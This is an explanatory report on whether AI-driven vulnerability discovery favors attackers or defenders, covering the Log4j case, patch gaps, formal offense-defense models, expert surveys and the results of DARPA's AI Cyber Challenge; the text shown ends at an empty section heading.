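# Automated bug finding and whether AI favors attackers or defenders

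## Software flaws and the claim that AI favors attackers

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break a program's security, for instance to read private data or take control of the machine. Nearly all large programs contain such flaws, and finding them used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. Large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous quantities of text and computer code, now do a good part of that work, both for people who repair software and for people who attack it. Which group gains more is an open question in computer security. It has drawn interest well beyond that field because some of the main arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that attackers gain more.

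### The life of a flaw

Log4j is free software that programmers build into applications to log what the applications do. In December 2021 a flaw in it caused an emergency across most of the world's computer networks. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first investigation by a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents.

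The flaw dates from July 2013, when a member of the public proposed a new feature for Log4j and supplied the code. The volunteers who maintain the software reviewed and accepted it. Under the right conditions, the feature unintentionally let an outsider run commands on a computer that used Log4j. Over the next eight years, programmers put Log4j into thousands of other packages, spreading the flaw.

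A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so called because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. An attacker who finds one can write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the vulnerability to do harm, and the victims have no fix to install. The Board looked at classified and public information and found no sign that anybody had used the Log4j flaw before December 2021. A defender could also have found it before then. Besides reading code by eye, defenders use fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which make it fail. Fuzzing is cheap and can run day and night, but it is best at catching mistakes that make a program crash, and the Log4j feature was working as designed.

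On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind Log4j, to report the flaw. The email included a proof of concept, code that demonstrates that a flaw is real. Researchers usually report flaws privately, and both sides keep quiet until a fix is ready. Apache judged that such an embargo would be impractical for such widely used software. Word may have gotten out early anyway. On December 1 and 2, a technology company saw activity that looked like someone testing the engineer's proof of concept.

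Apache's developers discussed the code for the Log4j fix on public pages from November 29, added the fix to the public copy of the program on December 5 and marked a trial version on December 6. An attentive reader can often work out a flaw from its fix. On December 9 a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to guess that somebody had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not confirm this. The time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed is called the patch gap. For Log4j, it began while ordinary users still had no finished upgrade to install.

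Apache then hurried the release, publishing the upgrade and the flaw's CVE number on December 10. CVE, or Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list of known vulnerabilities. It has one record for each vulnerability so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. From that day the flaw was an N-day, a vulnerability that is public and has a fix but remains open on machines that have not installed it. Attackers no longer had to discover the flaw themselves. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

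Installing the upgrade took longest. Apache had no list of the people who used Log4j, and many organizations did not know which of their programs contained it. They also had to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk that a hasty upgrade would break something. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. Researchers reported four more flaws in Log4j before the end of the year, and Apache issued three more upgrades. The Board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

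In some later cases, both fixes and attacks came faster. The team behind React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, received a private report of a critical flaw on November 29, 2025. According to the team's timeline (React, 2025), it had a fix on December 1, spent two days helping hosting companies put temporary protections in place, and published the fix on December 3. On December 5, the US government confirmed that attackers were using the flaw (Rapid7, 2025). In July 2026, the security firm Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher had found a flaw in the website software WordPress, saw attackers using that flaw less than two days after the fix came out.

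Defenders can also lose their head start altogether. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language, were preparing fixes for two critical flaws. PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose server-side language the survey firm W3Techs can identify. A forum user published the CVE numbers and the range of affected versions a day before the planned release, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes were out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*.

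Most vulnerabilities are never used in a known attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs, to separate the flaws that attackers do use from those they only could use. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. A failed attack counts, even one against a decoy machine, but scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or publishing a proof of concept does not. The catalog therefore leaves out flaws that have no remedy and flaws whose use in attacks left no evidence.

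### The offense-defense balance

Military scholars have long compared the resources needed to seize a position with those needed to hold it. The web page *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* gives the example of a medieval castle, which favored the defender because capturing it took many more people than keeping it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) traces the term "offense-defense balance" to this literature. In computer security, the balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. Offense dominance means that equal added spending or capability on both sides helps the attacker more.

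AI can increase the harm from attacks without changing the balance between attackers and defenders. Suppose that breaking into a company costs a criminal $10,000 and that preventing the break-in costs the company $50,000. If AI halves both costs, their ratio stays the same, but a company that would yield the criminal $7,000 becomes worth attacking. Murphy and Stone think this is the main danger for what they call trailing-edge organizations, meaning firms with old software and few security staff, which are slow to install fixes. In their view, such firms have been fairly safe so far only because there were too few skilled attackers to bother with them. A comparison of costs that assumes both sides will spend what they need to does not apply to firms that spend almost nothing on security.

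Attack and defense differ in several ways that seem to favor attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of AI agents in hacking contests, lists the usual ones but disputes that they make an attacker's advantage inevitable. An attacker needs one working exploit, while a defender must prevent every attack. Repairs are expensive and reach users slowly. An attacker can let an unreliable AI system try repeatedly, whereas a defender has to keep services running and can tolerate few mistakes.

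Other considerations favor defenders. An attack usually takes several steps after the first break-in, and the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that each step gives the defender a chance to notice. The maker of a program can also search it for flaws before releasing it, and one fix protects every user who installs it. Makers who keep their source code secret may have another advantage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that AI systems' results on tests where they can read the source code do not reliably carry over to settings where an attacker cannot see it.

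### The two claims

The general claim is that AI spreads destructive ability faster than protection, because anyone with access to a capable model gains skills that used to take years of training, while protection still depends on many people and institutions taking action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised a similar worry about technology in general. In computer security, Computer Weekly quoted Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as most worried by "the growing accessibility of potent cyber capabilities to new actors".

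The rival claim is that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who expect defenders to do well, and this view has some historical support. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, describes the alarm in the 2000s over easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit. Attackers adopted the tools, but serious defenders also used them to test their own systems. According to the commentary, the worst disruption tends to come before defenders have adapted. If that holds for AI, it could favor attackers for some years and then help defenders at least as much.

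British officials have supplied material for both sides. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that AI currently helps attackers much more. Chismon started from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that the attacker's problems are technical and the defender's are political. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and automated systems do well with such signals. A defender's success is harder to recognize, and a mistaken repair can take down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. But the NCSC has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute on the institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which examines how AI could bring "game-changing improvements for defence",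 including by making systems harder to break into.

Chismon's argument is strongest for work on live systems, such as installing a fix on a hospital's network. It is weaker for a developer who searches a program for flaws before releasing it, because the defender can also see clearly whether a test input crashes the program, and a mistake harms no one. Whether AI favors attackers or defenders may therefore depend on the stage of a flaw's life. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from a research center at Georgetown University, also rejects a single verdict for the whole field. So does a closely related paper by Andrew Lohn, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which lists forty-four ways AI could shift the balance.

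The PHP flaws of October 2026 could support the claim that AI favors attackers or the claim that it favors defenders. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The flaws then leaked, and attackers tried to exploit them before they were fixed.

### Why software is a place to test them

Computer security is a better field than most for testing the claim that AI favors attackers. AI is dual-use here, meaning useful for both protection and harm, in an unusually literal way, since a developer and a criminal can give the same model the same program and ask it to find the same flaws. Murphy and Stone note that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models good at code, and that an attacker needs a laptop, while the maker of a biological weapon needs a laboratory. A change in the balance between attackers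 and defenders should therefore show up early. Much of the evidence is also public, in CVE records, published fixes and the KEV catalog.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether AI favors attackers, and each addresses a different part of the question. Researchers use formal models to work out which conditions would favor attackers, and expert forecasts to learn which conditions specialists expect. Neither can establish what is happening now. A controlled competition comes closer to measuring this. Organizers who plant the flaws themselves know how many there are, so they can calculate what share an AI system finds, what share it repairs, and what that costs. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and a repair contest doesn't include attackers.

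Searches of software in real use find naturally occurring flaws, but the total number is unknown, so a count of several hundred could mean that the code is nearly clean or that it is far worse than anyone thought. Fixing these flaws hinders attackers only if they would have found the same ones. Experiments in which AI writes exploits measure how hard it is to turn a known flaw into a working attack, which is the attacker's next step. For N-days, this bears directly on the patch gap, because the faster attackers can write an exploit, the less time users have to install the fix. Laboratory experiments usually leave out the alarms and human defenders that a real attacker would have to get past.

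Records of real attacks show what criminals and spies do with the ability, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection. The Log4j investigators had a similar problem in a case that didn't involve AI. They concluded that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, but they had no authoritative source to check this against, since many organizations collected no information and reporting was largely voluntary.

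Data on patching cover the last stage, when fixes must reach machines in time. If AI speeds up the discovery and repair of flaws but installing the fixes takes as long as before, more N-days will be open at any one time, partly because defenders themselves found more flaws.

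## What theory and experts predicted

### Offense first, then defense

Much of the theory goes back to a question that has little to do with AI, which is whether attack becomes easier or harder when an attacker and a defender both double their effort. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) wrote the expected success of an attack as a function of what each side invests, and asked which side gains as both investments grow. They noted that a common definition of the balance rules out this question by treating the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million must just overcome $2 million.

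Garfinkel and Dafoe reached the same conclusion about two very different kinds of conflict: growth in investment helps the attacker while investments are small and the defender once they are large. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In an invasion, for example, a small army can't cover a long border, so the attacker masses troops at a thinly held point. If both armies grow somewhat, the attacker can push a bigger force through. But the border has a fixed length, and only so many soldiers can fight usefully at one point. Once the defender has filled the border, the attacker has to storm well-held positions, which by an old rule of thumb takes three attackers for each defender. France stopped its Maginot Line short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done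 better if both countries had had twice the resources.

In their model of software, flaws take the place of points on the border. A program has N vulnerabilities. The attacker has the resources to find A of them, and the defender, meaning everyone with an interest in fixing the program, has the resources to find D. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Any given flaw has a chance of (N − D)/N of having escaped the defender, so the expected number of zero-days in the attacker's hands is

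A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker's stock rises to 2.5 when each side finds five flaws, then falls to zero when each side finds all ten. It falls because the number of flaws is finite and because ties go to the defender, who can fix any flaw that both sides know about.

Under the same formula, one more find by the attacker adds (N − D)/N to the stock, and one more by the defender removes A/N. Equal extra effort therefore helps the attacker until A + D reaches N, which for evenly matched sides happens when each can find half of the flaws. Offense dominance ends there, but defense can still take far more work than attack. In a program with 1,000 flaws, the attacker needs about two finds to expect one zero-day if the defender has found 500, and about 100 if the defender has found 990. That is fifty times more work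 for the attacker, but the defender is still doing nearly ten times as much as the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe simplified their model by assuming that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear during the contest, and that effort finds flaws at a steady rate until none are left. They concluded that overlapping finds and diminishing returns would not change the overall pattern. Better tools have the same effect in the model as extra effort, so automation should help attackers up to a point and defenders after that. But highly optimized tools might find the same flaws as one another more often than human searchers do, which would help defenders from the start. They therefore called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they thought, automation would decisively favor defense if tools ever found large majorities of the flaws faster than programmers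 added new ones.

### Sparse and dense search

By 2026, AI systems were finding flaws fast enough to make that long run a practical matter. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (Chauvin, 2026) recast the argument in terms of how much of the world's code anyone examines. Until recently, there was so much software and skilled people had so little time that attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of it and rarely found the same flaws. An attacker's stock consists of the flaws it has found that defenders have not, so sparse search by defenders barely reduces it. Fuzzing changed this less than its low running cost would suggest, because it takes a lot of labor to set up and many important programs get little coverage even on OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source code.

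An AI model needs much less preparation, so defenders can apply it to far more code, which Chauvin calls dense search. In the limit, defenders would find every vulnerability and attackers would have no zero-days left.

To compare the two conditions, suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws and that each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it with probability p × (1 − p), so on average the attacker alone knows of 1,000 × p × (1 − p) flaws. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula with A and D both equal to 1,000 × p.

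| Chance p that a side finds a given flaw | Flaws each side finds | Flaws both sides find | Flaws only the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | fewer than 1 | about 20 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 980 | about 10 |

When each side finds 2 percent of the bugs, nearly everything the attacker finds is a zero-day, but the attacker finds little. At 50 percent each, the attacker has more than twelve times as many zero-days. At 90 percent, the attacker has 90, still more than four times the starting number. Both sides have to reach 98 percent before the attacker is back to about 20. The claim that AI "eventually" favors defense can therefore be true even if there is a long stretch when attackers are better off than they were before anyone had the tools.

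Chauvin's best guess is that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and older methods, has found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code that its users reviewed. Anthropic gave this AI model early to selected organizations, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software. Nobody had looked for flaws in most of that code before, and severe flaws are often easy to spot for anyone reading the right lines. The estimate depends on the total number of severe flaws in the code, which nobody can count, and Chauvin asks other specialists for their own estimates.

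In the example, if both sides find 75 percent of the flaws, the attacker is left with about 190. That count is past its peak but still far above the original 20. If defenders find 75 percent while attackers still find 2 percent, the attacker is left with five.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Independence is unlikely when both sides use the same model. If p is again 0.5 but each side also finds 90 percent of the flaws the other finds, the attacker alone holds 50 flaws, compared with 250 in the independent case. If the two sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker alone would hold none at any value of p. Chauvin suspects that attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model would find many of the same flaws. Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that two searches of one program may instead turn up different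 flaws, because AI output varies by chance, so the defender may be fixing one set while the attacker uses another. Attackers can also reduce the overlap by choosing where to look, and Chauvin notes that they already avoid code that defenders are known to fuzz.

Overlap can arise without any shared model, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose that half of the 1,000 flaws are easy, and each side has a 90 percent chance of finding any one of them, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 10 percent. Each side still finds 500 flaws, but 410 of them are the same, which leaves 90 that only the attacker finds. Now give both sides a better model that finds 99 percent of the easy flaws and half of the hard ones. The number that only the attacker finds rises to 130, because the attacker is most likely to be the only one to find a flaw when each side has a 50 percent chance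 of finding it, and the hard flaws have now reached that point. In War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense and strategy, Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the defender eventually finds every vulnerability "that can be discovered". Each generation of models may enlarge that set. Chauvin considers this a reasonable worry but bets against it, arguing that most severe flaws are shallow. The exceptions Chauvin lists include errors that depend on the exact timing of events and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, and Chauvin is least sure about the protocols.

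It also matters who searches first. If attackers get a 90 percent tool first, they hold 900 flaws until defenders catch up, and 90 afterwards. If defenders get it first, attackers never hold the 900. This is the case for giving defenders early access, as Project Glasswing did, but a head start wears off. If defenders find 75 percent of flaws and attackers find 2 percent, equal percentage-point gains still help the attackers, because the two percentages add up to less than 100. If attackers later reach 75 percent while defenders stay at 75, the number of flaws attackers hold rises from 5 to about 190. If defenders have meanwhile reached 99 percent, it rises only to between 7 and 8.

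Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 100 a year and defenders search the whole program once a year, finding each remaining flaw with probability p. The number left after each search settles at 100 × (1 − p)/p, which is 4,900 flaws at 2 percent, 100 at 50 percent and about 11 at 90 percent. This calculation is optimistic for defenders, since a flaw that has survived one search is probably hard to find and will probably survive the next. Still, it shows why searching regularly helps more than one large clean-up, and why Chauvin expects the largest effect once makers search new code before they release it.

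The model also treats a flaw as gone as soon as defenders find it, so it leaves out the patch gap. At a 90 percent detection rate, defenders find 900 flaws, and each fix opens its own patch gap. For this reason, Chauvin expects a rough 2026 and 2027, but still thinks defenders will eventually win the search for flaws.

### Do flaws run out, and do two people find the same one?

Security researchers debated these quantities long before AI was used to find bugs. Eric Rescorla's 2005 paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, was pessimistic. Rescorla found no clear evidence in public records that years of finding and fixing flaws had improved software. He also thought that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker probably has not found it and is unlikely to. In terms of the example, he thought p was so small that the defender's search barely reduces the attacker's stock of flaws. The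 search also does some harm, because every published fix opens a patch gap.

In a 2006 study, *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested whether a program's security flaws run out. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security, through fifteen releases over seven and a half years. About 62 percent of the flaws reported in that time had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, so their number was falling, but slowly, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD was a favorable case for running out of flaws, because much of its code stayed the same from release to release and its developers made the effort to look for them.

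Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds a flaw one party already knows about. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years before others made the flaw public, and others disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stock within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rate. They studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and Android, and estimated that independent searchers found 15 to 20 percent of them at least twice within a year.

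The gap between the two figures is not surprising. RAND's exploits came from people who meant to keep them and so had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted reports on some of the world's most closely watched software, where many researchers search the same code for rewards. Neither study observed attackers and defenders side by side. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the RAND study the most sophisticated analysis then available. It agreed with Rescorla, but they thought it inconclusive.

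If the two sides search independently, the chance that the other side has also found a flaw is simply the other side's p. A rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent then implies about 54 attacker-only flaws out of 1,000, and a rate of 15 to 20 percent implies about 130 to 160. Both rates put 2017 on the rising side of the curve, where more searching by everyone helps attackers. The real position was probably lower still, because overlap on easy flaws pushes the measured rate above the true average p. On this reading, Rescorla and the optimists can both be right, because he described sparse search accurately and OpenBSD shows what steady work on a fairly stable body of code can do.

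### What experts expected

Potter, Guo and colleagues also surveyed specialists. They emailed colleagues in universities and companies who work on both AI and security, and asked them to pass the survey on (snowball sampling). Of the 129 people who opened the survey, 34 finished it. Most of those who described themselves worked in industry. Fourteen had more than ten years of security experience, and 22 had three years or less.

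The question about the balance used a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 meant that only attackers would benefit from AI, 50 meant that both sides would benefit equally, and 100 meant that only defenders would. Thirty-five people answered it for three periods:

| Period | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 |
| Within 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Within 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 |

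On average, these experts expected a clear advantage for attackers until about 2027, a smaller one until about 2030, and parity by about 2035. Their answers varied widely, and about 29 percent expected defenders to have the advantage even within two years. The 35 respondents were not a random sample of experts. If they had been, the margin of error would put the two-year average between about 26 and 43, which is below parity, and the five-year average between about 36 and 51, which includes parity. The survey therefore gives stronger evidence that experts expected attackers to have an advantage than that they expected it to shrink. The ten-year average mostly reflects disagreement among the respondents, not a shared expectation of parity.

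On a five-point scale, the respondents rated AI's present usefulness at 3.2 for attacking computer systems and 2.7 for defending them. Over the next three to five years, they expected AI to help defenders most with detecting attacks and testing systems for flaws, and least with getting fixes installed. They also expected AI to be able to carry out attacks without human help sooner than defenses. Their reasons for the attackers' lead included the usual asymmetries between the two sides and the direct profit from a break-in. Those who expected the lead to shrink cited the defenders' larger budgets, better data and early access to new models.

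The survey asked about all of security, including phishing emails and faked video calls, which AI was already affecting heavily. The formal model covers only the search for unknown flaws. An expert could accept Garfinkel and Dafoe's whole argument and still answer 20, reasoning that most crime does not depend on zero-days. Chauvin makes a similar distinction, predicting that dense search will favor defense in the long run, while AI that breaks into live networks strongly favors attackers and may remain a serious problem for a long time.

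In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, 57 percent of respondents similarly said that AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. More than eight in ten also thought AI would very likely improve every defensive ability the survey listed, from finding vulnerabilities to responding to incidents. These answers are compatible because AI can help both sides while helping one more.

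Committees and individual experts have mostly predicted that AI will favor attackers at first and may help defenders later. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation with experts, concluded that advances in AI would probably favor attackers in the near term. In the accompanying press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, report co-author Paul England called the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" because continuous searching and fixing could replace occasional checks. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) were more pessimistic about the near term, arguing that the balance had long favored attackers and that AI threatened to "tip the scales completely". They also described how defenders might recover. AI would first help researchers, then become a regular part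 of how companies check their software, then repair flaws before release, and finally let organizations fix programs without waiting for the vendor. They labeled all of it speculation. Andrew Lohn did not name an overall winner.

The agreement among these forecasts deserves some weight, but less than their number suggests. The forecasters know one another's arguments, and nearly all of them rely on the same two, that attackers can accept failures and that fixes spread slowly. A mistake in either argument would affect nearly all the forecasts.

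### Predictions that data could contradict

Several of these forecasts can be tested against evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, is an early attempt. It used all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to compare firms that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, and outside researchers reported about half as many flaws in those firms' code. That drop is what we would expect if the firms were finding most of the flaws first, though researchers moving to other firms' code would also lower the count. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but only because there were more disclosures. The number exploited did not change. This is good evidence that attackers did not take advantage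 of the extra disclosures, but little evidence that they had fewer zero-days of their own.

Theory and forecasts together yield these predictions:

- Two teams that search the same program with the same model will mostly find the same flaws. If repeated searches keep turning up different ones, as Potter and colleagues suspect they might, dense search protects defenders much less than Chauvin expects.
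- No later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did. A successor that found more severe flaws in code that Mythos Preview had already covered would count heavily against Chauvin's estimate of 70 to 80 percent.
- Rediscovery will become more common than the 15 to 20 percent a year of 2017, at least in software that many people search with AI. A rate that stayed flat would mean that search is still sparse.
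- The number of zero-day attacks on densely searched products will fall, and so will their share of all disclosed flaws. A falling share with a steady number would fit a world in which defenders are mainly finding flaws that attackers would never have used.
- Any advantage that AI gives attackers will be largest around 2026 and 2027 and will have narrowed by about 2030. Defenders already ahead in 2026, or attackers still pulling away in 2030, would contradict the average expert in the 2025 survey.

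## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The models in the previous section depend on p, the share of a program's flaws that one side can find. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge could measure something close to p because they had planted the flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Teams had to build systems that find and fix flaws in real open-source software without human help.

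DARPA held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the AI Cyber Challenge winning team's report on its system, machines in that contest detected, exploited and repaired flaws in simplified programs. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software, gave teams access to language models and dropped exploitation. Its results therefore concern defenders' work, including finding flaws, which attackers also do.

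### The rules

Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the August 2024 semifinal to the final. The fullest account of the final is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study that drew on the code of all seven systems, the organizers' database and discussions with every team.

The organizers copied 24 open-source projects, including the data-transfer tool curl, the network analyzer Wireshark and the logging library Log4j, and put flaws into the copies. The final count was 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, modeled on old public flaws, because a language model might have read about a real one and its fix during training. A few were real flaws that turned up while they were preparing the tasks. DARPA used the altered copies only in the contest and kept the planted flaws out of the public code.

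The final had 48 scored tasks. In 16 of them, a system had to search a whole program for flaws. In the other 32, it received a proposed change to a program and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each task came with the program's source code and with harnesses, small programs that pass test input to one part of the software. A flaw counted only if input sent through a harness could crash the program. This rule could also cover flaws that don't normally cause a crash, because testers can build a program with extra checks that stop it when it does something dangerous. The planted flaws included some that would let an outsider run commands.

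Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored round opened on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could fix a system that malfunctioned. The competition server rejected any submission that arrived after a task's deadline.

The scoring favored repair. A proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that triggers the flaw, earned up to 2 points, and a working fix earned up to 6. A system could earn up to 1 point for a correct verdict on whether a warning from a scanning tool described a real flaw. It could earn up to 7 more by linking its proof, fix and verdict for the same flaw, but could lose up to 7 for linking them wrongly. Proofs, fixes and verdicts lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. The organizers tested each fix against the proofs from all the teams and checked that the program still worked.

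Wrong submissions lowered a team's score, but the penalty was small unless a large share of its submissions were wrong, so teams could submit some guesses. A team with half its submissions wrong on a task lost 6 percent of its points for that task, and a team with 60 percent wrong lost 13 percent. Both figures fit a penalty equal to the fourth power of the error rate.

### How the systems worked and why one of them won

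All seven systems ran fuzzers and used language models to write fixes. Four of them also used the models to find flaws in two ways. The models wrote starting inputs that helped the fuzzers get into parts of a program that random input rarely reaches. They also searched the code for suspicious places and tried to write inputs that would trigger the flaws. These four systems passed the models' results to the fuzzers, so a failed attempt could give a fuzzer a starting point close to the flaw.

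All the systems repaired bugs in much the same way. A model proposed a change, and the system rebuilt the program and checked that the input that had triggered the bug no longer did. Most systems then ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model tried again with the error messages.

The teams differed in how much they left to the models. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, broke the work into small fixed steps and avoided the most expensive models. Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave its models the most freedom. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, combined as many independent methods as it could, including eight different repair agents. One of the smallest teams, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, had AI write more than 90 percent of its system's code.

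Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80 percent more than Trail of Bits, which came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to reliability. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring to the end, while Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but then largely stopped scoring, probably because the test versions of Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space. The Lacrosse system's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its repair points to a bug in the code that submitted its fixes. Theori would have finished second if wrong submissions had not cost it 16 points. The reliability explanation is easier to believe because members of Team Atlanta helped write the paper and could easily have credited their win to better methods.

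After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested basic tools on each of the 63 flaws separately, under good laboratory conditions. Plain fuzzing, with up to six hours per harness, found 34. A very simple AI repair agent fixed 31 when given an input that triggered the flaw, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, fixed 33. The researchers concluded that a system that did only this, but did it reliably for all 143 hours, would have finished in the top three.

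Plain fuzzing missed 22 of the 54 planted flaws that the teams found. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of the difference, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Fourteen of the 22 were in Java, where plain fuzzing found 4 of 23 flaws, compared with 30 of 40 in C. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had a proposed code change that showed roughly where to look. Attackers could use the same skill to find a flaw from its published fix before users install the fix.

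### Counting the finds and fixes

The semifinal figures below come from DARPA (2024) and *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the contest's program manager, showed at the awards. The final's figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
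| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Fixed by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Fixed, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to submit a fix | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Many accounts of the final give 77 and 61 percent instead of 86 and 68 because they divide the same numbers of finds and fixes by a total of 70 flaws rather than 63. Carney gave the total as 70, as did DARPA in an interview about the contest. DARPA later corrected it to 63 in an editor's note to its press release, giving no reason beyond "further review". Under the rules, the organizers decided what counted as a separate flaw after the round, using the teams' submissions as well as their own test cases.

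The same press release mislabels the patching figures. DARPA wrote that teams patched 68 percent of the vulnerabilities "identified", up from 25 percent in the semifinal, but both figures are shares of all the planted flaws. Teams patched 80 percent of the flaws they identified in the final, up from, coincidentally, 68 percent in the semifinal. Most of the progress came from finding flaws. The share of flaws found more than doubled between the two rounds, while the share of found flaws that teams patched rose by only 12 percentage points. Besides better AI, the gain in finding could also reflect the extra year teams had to build, the three practice rounds before the final, and changes to the projects and rules.

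The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, and no single system came close to that. Team Atlanta's submitted 43 correct proofs and 31 correct fixes, counting real flaws as well as planted ones. Running all seven therefore found considerably more flaws than running the best one, but fewer than if the systems had missed flaws independently. Six of the seven each submitted at least 28 correct proofs. One of the six was the system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, and FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, the team's own account, counts six of its 28 finds as real flaws, which leaves 22 planted ones. If six systems had each found a random 22 of the 63 planted flaws, together they would have missed about five. All seven together missed nine, even though the stronger systems probably found well over 22 each. This fits with some flaws being easy for all the systems to find and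 others hard.

### The price of a fix

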